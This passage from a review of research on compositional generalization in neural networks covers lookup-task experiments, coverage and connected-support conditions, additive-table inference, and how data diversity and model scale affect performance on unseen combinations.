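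The 0.04 may have a second cause. Sequences in the same class tend to end the same way. In one class of 38, for instance, most end with concatenate or union followed by shift. Splitting by whole class therefore keeps some endings out of training, so the models are tested on unfamiliar positions and pairings as well as unfamiliar functions. The lookup result doesn't have this problem because its split was random, and accuracy there was still zero.

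### An earlier puzzle

The lookup task comes from *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), whose results had been hard to explain. The models applied five steps, each of which was one of four lookups or a step that does nothing, which allows 5^5 = 3,125 sequences. Step-by-step models trained on only 30–100 sequences handled all 3,125 almost perfectly, while direct models failed to generalize even after training on 2,000. But when the task was to apply one of 25 lookups and one of 25 rearrangements of the letters' positions, training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough for direct models to succeed.

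Ramesh and colleagues attributed the failure to the Transformer's fixed series of layers, because a direct model has to fit all five steps into one pass through them. If it performs F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can do F and then G. To do G and then F, it needs another copy of F in a layer after G. They proved that a direct model capable of all the combinations exists, but training did not produce it.

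Pruthi and colleagues emphasize the data more. They think the direct models in the earlier study scored low rather than zero because the reported averages included training sequences and because the do-nothing steps created equivalents of those sequences.

Equivalence doesn't explain the success with rearrangements, though, because all 625 pairs compute different functions. You can identify a pair's lookup from its output on a string of six identical letters, and then its rearrangement from its output on a string of six different letters. So a direct model can sometimes learn to compute a function that no training sequence computes, which means that shared equivalents aren't always necessary. Ramesh and colleagues suspect it helps that a lookup changes what the letters are while a rearrangement changes where they are, so neither step needs the other's result.

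The failure also depends on the network's design. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that chain two facts, like "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". They left 5% of the facts out of the chained training questions. An ordinary Transformer learned those facts but never learned to chain them with one another, however long it trained. Models that ran the same four layers at least twice before answering did learn to. Kohli and colleagues attribute the difference to where the facts are stored. If a fact is available only in the early layers, an ordinary model can't use it for the second step, but a model that goes through those layers again can.

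### Coverage of positions and pairs

Step-by-step models have a weakness of their own, which is that they depend on where each function appeared in training. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with two numbers. Let *p* be a function's share of some position in the training sequences and *q* its share of that position in the test. The divergence at that position is

*D* = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*)

where the sum runs over all functions. The *position-wise* measure is the average of *D* over all positions. The *pair-wise* measure applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions, wherever in the sequence they occur.

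For example, if sort comes first in 90% of training sequences and filter in the other 10%, but each comes first in half of the test sequences, *D* for the first position is about 0.51. Like the divergence used for CFQ, *D* is 0 when the training and test shares are equal, but unlike that divergence, it becomes infinite if a function comes first in some test sequence but never in training.

To vary coverage, Pruthi and colleagues made half the functions more common at each position in training and the other half more common in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the position-wise measure rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. Changes in pairs mattered less on the lookups, where accuracy dropped only in the most extreme case, when some pairs were missing from training.

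Biased sampling also reduces variety, and the strongest setting left only 50 of the 360 sequences. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained other models on equally few sequences without the bias. Lack of variety explained part of the fall on the string functions, but nearly all of the fall on the lookups came from the shift in positions.

The step-by-step models of Ramesh and colleagues had failed in the same way. In most of that study, each lookup function belonged to one position. Allowing any function in any position gives 21^5 sequences, or about four million. The models could not handle functions outside their usual positions unless training included some examples of this, and 100 such examples gave only limited success. They had apparently learned every function in a form that they could not use in every position.

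Equivalents make this worse because they allow shortcuts to produce the right answer. On the string functions, step-by-step models often wrote a wrong intermediate result and then the right final answer. On the lookups, which have no equivalents, the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole chain of steps.

### The coverage principle

A related idea applies to the inputs of a single task. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that generalize only by identifying interchangeable fragments of input. Suppose the training data give Steventon as the birthplace of both "the author of *Emma*" and "Cassandra Austen's sister". This is some evidence that the two phrases refer to the same person. If the data also state that the author of *Emma* died in 1817, the learner can infer that Cassandra Austen's sister died that year.

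One match could be a coincidence, since different people share birthplaces. Chang and colleagues therefore call two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent if they occur in at least *k* shared contexts in the training data and give the same result in every one. Two inputs are linked if they differ only by swapping such fragments. They define coverage as the set of all inputs that a chain of links connects to a training example. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the term. Under the coverage principle, if a learner can generalize only through these swaps, the training data do not constrain its answers outside this set.

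In their experiments, Transformers computed *f₂*(*f₁*(*x₁*, *x₂*), *x₃*), where *f₁* and *f₂* were random tables over 50 symbols. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at 2%, which is chance. This is weaker support than it seems, because those test inputs required random table entries that never appeared in training, which the models could not infer. The results for inputs whose parts had all appeared in training are more informative. The models learned to handle these inputs sooner when more shared contexts showed that the fragments were interchangeable. Doubling the number of symbols required nearly five times as many training examples, and this rate did not improve as models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

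The principle doesn't limit every learner. Chang and colleagues mention that a model might also generalize by discovering a general property of a function, such as that the order of its inputs doesn't matter, or by using the same operation at several steps. They deliberately rule out both by using random tables, but ordinary language and programs offer many such opportunities.

### What counts as new

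Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test combination is truly new only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. They tested this on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, where Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, had to predict a program's output. They chose nine functions, each with six different programs in the benchmark. After further training that included four of the six, the model became much better at predicting the outputs of the other two. When the training left out those four, the model improved only slightly on most functions. Replacing the functions' names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not just matching names to answers.

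This is a small test, and some functions behaved differently. Performance on one of them, minLength, improved even without its equivalents in training, perhaps because other programs in the training data did something similar. Pruthi and colleagues also could not control how real programs differ in length, libraries and structure, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only reason for the gains.

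Real training data often contains equivalents of test problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for items that match a test problem in content but not in wording. One test problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while a program in the training data does the same job by calling itself on each inner list.

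Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. They searched all the later-stage training data but only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true CodeForces figure may be higher. The filters that developers use to remove test problems from training data work mostly by comparing text, and the best one the researchers tried caught only 6.5% of the matches.

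Even an entirely new function may require little that is new. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network, for example, is tested on a new invented language each time. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained it and got 95.2% accuracy on new instructions. But in 178 of the 200 test languages, the rules combined forms in a way that had already occurred in training, with different words. In training, every function word had produced at least two copies or parts of its arguments; for example, "dax fep" produced red red red. When Willkomm and colleagues introduced a word that returned just one argument, so that "dax fep" would mean red, the network got nothing right. It also failed to chain two rules in cases where it answered each part correctly.

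Whether a combination is new depends on what a model must do to handle it, which is much harder to check than whether the same words appeared in training. For short programs, researchers can run two versions on a thousand inputs and compare the outputs. They have no such test for requests in ordinary language, where two good answers rarely match word for word. For example, translating a letter and then shortening it may or may not require the same skill as shortening it first.

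## When the missing combinations can be inferred

Sometimes the training data do determine what belongs in an empty cell. The simplest case is a table of sums, in which each row *a* has a number u(a), each column *b* has a number v(b), and the score in a cell is

score(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

Suppose training shows three of four cells:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | 2 | 5 |
| a₂ | 4 | ? |

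Going from b₁ to b₂ adds 3 in the first row, so it must also add 3 in the second, and the missing score is 7. Adding the two neighbouring cells and subtracting the opposite corner gives the same answer, 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. Smolensky's code for "black cat" follows from the other three codes in the same way.

Now take a light with two switches that is on (1) when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive or.

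| | Second switch down | Second switch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First switch down | 0 | 1 |
| First switch up | 1 | ? |

The same calculation gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, but with both switches up the light is off, so the right answer is 0.

One number separates the two tables:

contrast = score(a₁, b₁) − score(a₁, b₂) − score(a₂, b₁) + score(a₂, b₂)

The contrast is 2 − 5 − 4 + 7 = 0 in the first table and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 in the second. A nonzero contrast means there is an *interaction*, where the effect of the combination is not the sum of its parts' separate effects. Harm can be an interaction, since two cleaning products that are safe separately can give off a poisonous gas when mixed.

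Calculating the contrast requires all four cells, so we can't tell from three training cells whether the factors interact. Complete blocks elsewhere in a larger table can make additivity more plausible but can't prove it for the missing cell.

### Which cells have to be filled

In a larger additive table, each cell's score is still its row's number plus its column's number. You can draw a point for each row and column, and link a row to a column if their shared cell is in the training data. You can then set one row's number to 0, because adding an amount to every row number and subtracting it from every column number leaves all the scores unchanged. Each known cell in that row gives you a column's number, each known cell in those columns gives you another row's number, and so on along the links. If the links connect all the points, you can fill in the whole table.

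The missing scores can't all be inferred if the rows and columns fall into two groups with no training cell linking them. Adding 1 to every row number in one group and subtracting 1 from every column number in the same group leaves the training scores unchanged, but it changes the scores in cells that pair a row from one group with a column from the other. Both versions therefore fit the data equally well. *Connected support* rules this out by requiring that no group of parts be cut off from the rest by appearing only with each other in training. A training set of black dogs and white cats fails this condition, because no example links "black" or "dog" to "white" or "cat".

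In a 10 by 10 table, the rows and columns make 20 points, and each training cell links one row to one column. Connecting all 20 points takes at least 19 cells, and one full row plus one full column is enough (10 + 10 − 1 = 19). A much larger training set can still fail if its cells are in the wrong places. For example, the 81 cells where the first nine rows meet the first nine columns, plus the cell in the bottom right corner, make 82 cells that include every row and column but leave the other 18 cells undetermined.

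With three or more factors, connected support is still necessary but no longer enough. Suppose all the small animals in training are white, all the large ones are black, and both groups include cats and dogs. "Cat" and "dog" link all the parts together, but size and colour always change together, so their effects can't be separated and the score for a large white cat is undetermined.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition that works for any number of factors. It represents each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every value the combination contains. In an additive table, the data determine a new combination's score if its list is a weighted sum of the training combinations' lists, with weights that add up to 1. In the first table above, the weights are +1, +1 and −1. The combinations that meet this condition form the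 *affine hull* of the training combinations.

A few combinations can have a very large affine hull and so determine many others, but only if the table is additive. With ten factors of ten values each, 91 combinations can determine all ten billion. Any one combination and the 90 others that differ from it in a single value are enough. Combinations drawn at random can also work. For *m* factors with *d* values each, Mahajan and colleagues proved that 2*cd*(*m* + 1 + ln *d*) random combinations are enough with probability at least 1 − 1/*c*. With ten factors, ten values and *c* = 10, about 2,700 random combinations have at least a 90% chance of determining all the rest.

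### From scores to photographs

Real tasks don't come with one number per cell. Mahajan and colleagues worked with photographs, and with datasets such as Waterbirds, which shows waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water and land. They assume that each factor value assigns every possible image *x* an *energy* E, which is low if the image fits that value and high if it doesn't. The probability of an image, given a combination *z* of values z₁ to z_m, is then

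p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z)

where Z(z) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So for any one image, the logarithms of the probabilities form an additive table, apart from the constants. If training has no waterbirds on land, one can add the log-probabilities for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, subtract the one for landbirds on water, and rescale. This is a much weaker assumption than saying that the photograph itself is a sum of a bird picture and a background picture. It can still be false, as it would be if waterbirds, but not landbirds, changed colour on land.

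An ordinary classifier trained to predict bird and background together learns to give the missing combination zero probability. Compositional risk minimization first trains a classifier that sums a separate score for each factor. It then uses the training images to calculate a constant for every combination, including the missing one, and treats all combinations as equally likely.

Mahajan and colleagues removed one combination at a time from several datasets. The table shows accuracy on the combination the classifier handled worst, averaged across the removed combinations.

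| Dataset | Ordinary training, one missing | New method, one missing | New method, none missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 39.0 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift (cat or dog, indoors or outdoors) | 60.5 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences, negation) | 7.5 | 58.7 | 74.7 |

The method recovers most of the lost accuracy, although the theorem guarantees full recovery. The theorem requires a perfect fit to the training distribution, and real photographs and sentences may not have additive energies. Some of the improvement comes from correcting for how common each combination is. Existing methods that do this reached 75.5% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on MultiNLI, but on CelebA the best existing method was 14 points behind this one.

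A model is not guaranteed to get missing combinations outside the affine hull right. Mahajan and colleagues proved this for two factors with the same method as in the table of sums. They shifted one group's energies up for one factor and down for the other, so the model still fit the training data perfectly but got a missing combination wrong.

### Shapes that cover each other

Producing an image from known factors raises a different problem, because objects in a scene can hide one another. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) studied images of two coloured shapes on a black canvas. The network received each shape's position, type, size and colour and drew the picture. In most training images, one shape kept a standard setting while the other varied freely, which roughly corresponds to one full row and one full column in a table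 of all combinations. The test images could combine any two settings.

The drawings were scored with R², which is 1 for a perfect drawing and 0 for one no better than the average image. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on familiar combinations and −0.50 over the whole range. A network of about the same size that drew each shape separately and laid one over the other scored 0.96 and 0.95, respectively.

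Their theorem explains when the second network must succeed. The training data need *compositional support*, which means that every value of every part in the test also appears in training. They also need *sufficient support*, which means that training reveals enough of each part to reconstruct it. If a front shape always hides the same corner of the shape behind it, for instance, no amount of data shows what that corner looks like. If both conditions hold, the functions are smooth, the network has the correct rule for putting the parts together, and it fits the training data perfectly, then it is right on every combination. (The proof also needs one known starting point, though the experiments worked without it.)

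Wiedemer and colleagues then deliberately violated the conditions. When the two shapes' settings were always so similar that part of the rear shape stayed hidden, R² over the whole range fell to 0.59. When they left out a range of positions, the errors appeared exactly in that range. But a version with transparency, which formally violates sufficient support, generalized even better than the original. The conditions are therefore enough for success but not always necessary.

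A wider band of similar settings worked well. Positions are continuous, so within the band one shape can move slightly while the other stays still, and the effects of these small moves add up to larger ones. Black dogs and white cats alone are not enough, because there are no such small steps between "cat" and "dog".

The ordinary network had the same training data, so the difference in results came from the built-in rule for combining the shapes. People know that rule for overlapping shapes, but as Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge, a network would have to learn the rule for language because nobody knows it in advance.

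### When a model misses an answer the data determine

A network might learn to add even without a built-in rule for it. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out when this happens in *kernel models*. These models compare a new input with every training example, multiply each example's learned weight by its similarity to the input, and add up the results. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel models if their internal representations hardly change during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied the case where the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

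They proved that the answer of such a model is a sum, with one term for each part and one for each group of parts that occurred together in training. For two factors, the answer on a training combination is

f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

and on a new combination it is only f₁(a) + f₂(b). The pair term lets the model fit any training table, including exclusive or, but it is no help in a cell that training left empty. On new combinations of two factors, these models can only add.

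A kernel model therefore can't do some very simple reasoning. If it learns that A and B belong to the same class, and that B and C do too, it can't infer that A and C do, as a person can, because "same or different" has the same structure as the two light switches. But it can infer that A is larger than C after learning that A is larger than B and B is larger than C, since it only has to give each item a rank and subtract one rank from another.

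With three factors, a model can sometimes infer missing combinations even when the factors interact, as long as training covers the pairs that interact. In one task, a context determines which of two features matters. The model can in principle solve this for new pairs of features if it has seen each feature value in each context, because the answer depends only on the context-feature terms. Consistent with this, the puzzle network in *Compositional-ARC* handled new triples of changes far better after seeing the pairs.

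Even when adding is the right rule and the data determine every answer, the model may add incorrectly. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave a kernel model the task of adding two numbers between −4 and 4, with only the pairs that include a 0 in training. These 17 pairs form one full row and one full column, the minimum for a 9 by 9 table. But the model splits each training answer between the terms for the parts and the term for the pair, and on a new combination the pair's share is lost. They call this a *memorization leak*. The model's answer is the true answer multiplied by

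*pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

where *S* is the weight that the internal representation gives to each part on its own, and *p* is the number of values whose full row and column are in training. With *S* = 0.4 and *p* = 1, this is two thirds, so the model answers 4 when the sum is 6. With *p* = 3, it rises to about 0.86.

Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, made the same error when Lippl and Stachenfeld trained them to add the values of two handwritten digits. Their answers were too small by a roughly constant factor, and the error shrank with more rows and columns in training, as the formula predicts. On the hardest version of the context task, deep networks did worse than chance because they relied on the context alone, which gave the right answer for two thirds of the training data. The proofs don't cover networks whose representations change a lot during training, and Lippl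 and Stachenfeld didn't test language models. But the experiments show that an ordinary network can fail to find the answer even with connected support.

### Who supplies the factors

The factors in these experiments were chosen in advance. Wiedemer and colleagues gave the network each shape's true position and colour, and Mahajan and colleagues used photographs labelled with bird and background. Real data rarely come with a list of factors, and theorems about the right factors don't apply to a network that picks out the wrong ones.

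*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) partly solves this. It studies networks that generate an image by adding together separately generated parts. Under certain conditions, such a network can recover the factors from the images alone and then generate every combination of their values. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) has a similar result for scenes made of separate objects. Both results require images that really are sums of this kind, which excludes most kinds of interaction between the parts.

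A more recent theorem does not require additivity. Aragam, Lyu and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation*, consider *d* hidden factors that pass through an unknown nonlinear function to produce the data. The training data are one base collection, in which every factor varies around 0, and *d* others, each of which shifts the average of one factor. With two factors, the averages are (0, 0), (a, 0) and (0, a), and the model must generate data for (a, a). They proved that, as the amount of data grows without limit, a suitable network trained on these *d* + 1 collections will generate the right distribution for any combination of shifts. With ten factors, 11 collections are enough for all 1,024 combinations of shifted and unshifted factors.

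The network doesn't need the factor values of each example, but it must be given the collection each example came from and how far that collection's average was shifted. The unknown function must be the same for all examples, and any change in the factors must change the output by a comparable amount, so that the effects of different factors can't cancel out. Training must also find a nearly optimal fit.

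This can work without additivity, even though exclusive or shows that three cells don't determine the fourth, because the fourth cell isn't quite empty. Aragam and colleagues assume that each factor follows a bell curve, so every combination has some chance of appearing in every collection. If the shift is four standard deviations, the second factor reaches 4 in about one in 30,000 examples from the (4, 0) collection. The theorem is therefore about combinations that are very rare in training rather than absent, and it doesn't give the amount of data needed to learn from them.

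### Familiar factors, unfamiliar observations

Even a correct list of factors may not help a network that receives only raw inputs. A red cup and a red tablecloth may both be familiar, but in a photograph of the cup on the cloth, the cup's outline almost disappears. This combination has *factor support*, because every factor value occurred in training, but it lacks *observation support* if the image is unlike any in the training data. The network may then misread the factors before it can combine them.

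*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with *world models*, networks that predict how an action will change a scene so that a robot or program can plan ahead. In one case, the models learned from recordings of an expert pushing a T-shaped block to a target. The test was to move to a corner without touching the block. Each position and move in the test was familiar, but many of the combinations were rare or absent in training.

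Some of the models received images, while others received the true positions of everything in the scene. On tasks that only required moving through free space, the models given true positions planned at least as well as on their original task. The models given images often did worse, which suggests that some of their errors came from misreading the scene.

Unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation, though. In a task with two rooms, only the moving agent's position changed, so the test images were as familiar as the training images. The image-based models predicted the scene more accurately than on the original task but planned worse. Nam and colleagues suspect the learned representations distorted differences in position that matter for planning.

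### When the parts interact

Tasks that involved pushing, grasping or inserting an object were harder. Even the models with true positions planned worse on them than on their original tasks, and their prediction errors often grew ten to a thousand times larger. In free space, a step to the left has much the same effect wherever the agent is, so the effects of position and action are roughly additive, but next to a block, the effect of the same step depends on the block's position and orientation.

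The recordings also contain little evidence about the effects of actions. If the expert always does the same thing in a given situation, a model can ignore the action, predict what usually happens next, and make no errors in training. In a table with situations as rows and actions as columns, each row would have only one filled cell, so no row would link one action to another. Nam and colleagues found signs that the trained models were ignoring actions. Changing the action affected the models' predictions less in situations where the expert's behaviour was most uniform.

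Missing combinations can still be inferred when parts interact, provided each interaction involves only a few parts. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes a theorem that extends the additive results to smooth functions with interactions up to a fixed order. Similarly, in a table with three factors of two values each, seven cells determine the eighth if pairs interact but all three together have no further effect. The eighth equals the sum of the three cells that differ from it in one value, minus the sum of the three that differ in two, plus the one that differs in all three. Interactions increase the data needed, however. With ten factors of ten values each, the minimum number of training combinations rises from 91 without interactions to 3,736 when every pair may interact.

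The number could be much smaller if most parts don't interact. Nam and colleagues point out that how a block moves when a gripper touches it may depend on only a few features of the scene. If training covers the relevant combinations of those features, the scene as a whole can be new without requiring the model to predict anything unfamiliar. They present this as a favourable case, because the network must also have learned each local rule correctly, and fitting the expert's recordings perfectly doesn't ensure that.

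## What more data and larger models change

If a network fails on black cats, its developers can try a larger network or more data. The new data could be more photographs of combinations already in the training set, such as black dogs and white cats, photographs of some of the missing combinations, or photographs that introduce new colours and species and so increase the number of possible combinations. Studies of scale reach conflicting conclusions partly because they increased different things.

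### Tasks made by adding matrices

The clearest evidence in favour of scale comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They invented a family of tasks whose parts are known exactly. Each part is a *weight matrix*, a table of numbers that sets how strongly each input affects each unit of a small network. To make a task, they pick up to *K* of *M* matrices, multiply each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and add them up. The sum defines a small network that turns an input *x* into an output:

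output = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + … + z_KΘ_K) *x*)

The Θs are the chosen matrices, and the zs are their strengths. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share.

ReLU prevents the outputs from adding up the way the matrices do. Suppose there are two inputs and one unit, so that each matrix is a pair of numbers, and take the matrices (2, −1) and (−1, 3). For the input (−1, 1), the first matrix alone gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second at half strength gives 2. These separate outputs add up to 2, but the combined matrix gives −3 + 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A learner that only adds outputs misses this interaction and will get new tasks wrong.

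The learner was a *multilayer perceptron*, one of the simplest network designs, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. It received *x* and a description of the task and had to produce the output. Nothing in its design reflected that tasks are sums of matrices. Redhardt and colleagues trained it on some of the tasks, with an unlimited supply of fresh inputs, and tested it on the rest.

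There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 matrices and 4,960 ways to choose three of 32, before counting the strengths. Redhardt and colleagues varied *M*, *K* and the share of tasks they held out, up to 99.9%. Performance on held-out tasks rose with the number of training tasks. The number of training tasks the network needed to reach an R² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, which grows exponentially with *K*. Transformers needed less data than the perceptron.

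Larger networks also did better when training included enough tasks. This was not guaranteed, because a larger network has more capacity to memorize its training tasks without learning what they share.

The form of the task description made surprisingly little difference. With *M* = 16 and *K* = 3, the scores on held-out tasks were:

| Description the network receives | R² |
| --- | --- |
| List of strengths | 1.00 |
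| The same list after a fixed rotation | 1.00 |
| Sentence, such as "Use module A and module B" | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by another neural network | 0.95 |
| List scrambled by shuffling intervals | 0.98 |
| Worked examples of the task | 0.97 |

Scrambled lists and worked examples required larger networks. In all six cases, a simple readout could recover the parts from the trained network's internal activity.

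Redhardt and colleagues also proved that the network doesn't have to be enormous. For bounded inputs and strengths, a multilayer perceptron can reproduce the whole family to within an error ε if its number of neurons is a constant multiple of

1/√ε + *M*

Going from 16 to 32 matrices multiplies the number of three-matrix combinations by almost nine, but it at most doubles the number of neurons the network needs. A network that memorized each combination as a separate task would need room for all of them.

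However, the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Redhardt and colleagues leave that question open, but suggest that training tends to favour simple solutions and that the general solution becomes simpler relative to memorizing as *M* grows. That would explain their results, but the direct models of Ramesh and colleagues showed that it can't always be relied on.

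### Missing, isolated and rare parts

Success also depended on which tasks were in the training set. In another experiment with 16 matrices, Redhardt and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the training tasks. Performance fell when they left some matrices out entirely, and when they split the matrices into groups that never appeared together. They proved that no learner is guaranteed to succeed in the second case, where the training tasks lack what is called connected support.

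A few very frequent matrices did not harm performance, but a few very rare ones noticeably lowered it. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorize the few tasks that contain a rare part, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the part in a reusable form. If this also holds for language models, a mostly English training set is not a problem in itself, as long as Spanish appears in enough different tasks.

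In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar when a language model wrote Bash pipelines, which are chains of text-processing commands. For example, "head -5 | sort -r" takes the first five lines of a file and sorts them in descending order. The model first learned every command individually, then trained on pipelines that contained only some of them. On new pipelines, it improved less with commands that had never appeared in a training pipeline, much like the SCAN networks that had seen "jump" only by itself.

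### More examples of the same combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to name two factors in a picture, such as the colour and identity of a digit. In one setting, each factor had three values, and each value appeared in training with two values of the other factor, so training covered six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on new pictures of those six, but accuracy dropped by 27–95% on the other three. The drop varied by factor, and in every dataset accuracy on at least one factor fell by only 3–17%.

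In a three-by-three table with one cell missing from each row and column, the six remaining cells still connect all the row and column values. If the table were additive, those six cells would determine the missing three. The networks failed even though Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each one by its accuracy on the test combinations, which should have inflated the networks' scores.

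They then tested whether more pictures of the same combinations would help. Quadrupling the training set, from 7,500 pictures to 30,000, still left accuracy 60–80% lower on unseen combinations. On two of the datasets, they used up to 120,000 pictures and got the same result. But this test used *k* = 1, so each colour appeared with only one digit, like the black dogs and white cats. The result is therefore weak evidence about what more examples do when the combinations are connected.

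*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. Sethi and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on simple drawings of four shapes in eight colours, which makes 32 combinations. They kept the total number of images fixed and varied how many combinations those images covered. For example, 10,000 images could cover eight combinations with 1,250 images each, or 24 combinations with about 417 each.

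The models did better when the training images covered more combinations of shape and colour, whatever the total number of images tested. With 10,000 images covering 24 combinations, they drew the right shape in the right colour for every held-out combination. Increasing the number of images from 5,000 to 15,000 without adding combinations did not consistently improve the results.

A model that generates its own training data can have the same problem. In one of Shin and colleagues' tasks, a network had to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. The researchers made longer strings by joining shorter ones and labeled them using the network's own answers for the pieces. This worked well on average for strings of up to 83 symbols. But a run that crosses the join can be longer than any run in either piece, and the method never labels such a string correctly. When the crossing run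 was three symbols longer than any other, accuracy was close to zero, however many strings the network had trained on.

### More partners for each value

In another experiment, Sethi and colleagues varied the numbers of shapes, colours and combinations. Every model trained on about 15,000 images. The table shows the six settings with the fewest combinations for their size, along with the minimum number needed to connect all the shapes and colours (shapes + colours − 1).

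| Shapes × colours | Training combinations | Minimum to connect | Held-out accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 8 | 8 | 11 | 38.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 15 | 42.0 |
| 4 × 16 | 16 | 19 | 59.1 |
| 4 × 8 | 16 | 11 | 89.6 |
| 8 × 16 | 32 | 23 | 100 |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 15 | 100 |

The three poor results came from settings with too few combinations to link all the shapes and colours, or barely more than enough. The models still got 38–59% right there, so something in their design or in the images must favour separating shape from colour. Accuracy was 100% in the other six settings, where each shape appeared with at least six colours on average. The data can't show whether the number of colours per shape matters more than the total number of combinations, because the two rose together.

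Accuracy on most other pairs of factors also improved as the models saw more combinations, though here the number of images grew too. When the models had to draw an arrow at a given position and angle, they got the angle right 5.6% of the time after training on a quarter of the combinations and 100% after training on three quarters. Combining size and shape was harder, and after training on three quarters of the combinations, the models got the size right only 72.3% of the time. The researchers suspect this is because size and shape interact, since the same radius gives a triangle and a circle different outlines. Accuracy on the pair of shape and count did not improve. In 79% of those drawings, objects touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape.

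Coverage can also improve because there are more values, such as more verbs or colours. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained simulated robots to obey commands like "push red cone", using a third of the possible commands in each experiment. With six verbs, six colours and five objects, the robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised. With four verbs, four colours and three objects, they carried out 29%.

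A third of the commands, though, meant 60 training commands with the large vocabulary and only 16 with the small one, so each verb appeared in an average of ten training commands with the large vocabulary and four with the small one. Training lasted equally long, so the robots with the small vocabulary practised each command almost four times as much, but the extra practice did not help them with new commands. The small vocabulary also kept the two sideways pushes, which the robots were slowest to learn, and dropped two easier verbs. But robots with either vocabulary did equally well on the commands they had practised, so harder verbs probably don't explain most of the difference on new commands.

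Tinker and colleagues think how much training is needed may depend on the sum of the numbers of words rather than their product. In an additive table with three factors, the minimum number of commands does depend on the sum. It is 15 for the large vocabulary (6 + 6 + 5 − 2) and nine for the small one. The robots were trained on four times the minimum in one case and less than twice in the other.

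The same arithmetic largely reconciles the results of Redhardt and colleagues with those of Uselis and colleagues. If training includes a tenth of all possible choices of three matrices, each matrix appears in about two training choices when there are eight matrices, about ten when there are 16, and about 46 when there are 32. So when Redhardt and colleagues scale the data, each matrix gets many more partners, even if the share of held-out tasks stays the same. Uselis and colleagues conclude that diversity matters rather than scale, but they too found that accuracy improved with more values per factor or more partners per value.

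The results for images are less encouraging, because high accuracy required training on most of the grid. When training covered less than a tenth of the combinations, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on the rest was no better than chance. Accuracy was 60–80% at moderate coverage and passed 90% on most datasets only when training covered more than three quarters of the combinations. That is far more than an additive table needs, and while such coverage is feasible with two factors, it is not with ten.

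Pretraining on large image collections reduces this requirement but doesn't remove it. Uselis and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal representations of several pretrained networks, including CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. The classifiers did better than networks trained from scratch, but they still improved as their training data covered more combinations. Pairings such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent even in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images.

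### Scaling in language tasks

Early experiments on language increased the number of examples while keeping the model fixed. In *-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) generated up to 41 times as many questions as the original CFQ contains and trained a Transformer on between 10,000 and almost 900,000 of them. On a random split, errors stopped falling after a few hundred thousand examples. When the test combinations differed moderately from those in training (a compound divergence of 0.2), the model made about ten times as many errors, even with the largest training set, but more data was still reducing them.

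Tsarkov and colleagues also enlarged the language from 412 rules to 799, which roughly tripled the error rate at which the model levelled off. Adding about 15 grammar rules for new sentence structures raised this rate almost as much as the whole extension did, while adding almost 190 rules for new words raised it considerably less. A larger vocabulary helped in the robot study, but there the new words fitted into the same three-word pattern, whereas new sentence structures create new ways of combining everything else. The researchers suspect that the errors levelled off mainly because the Transformer had a fixed size and a fixed amount of computation.

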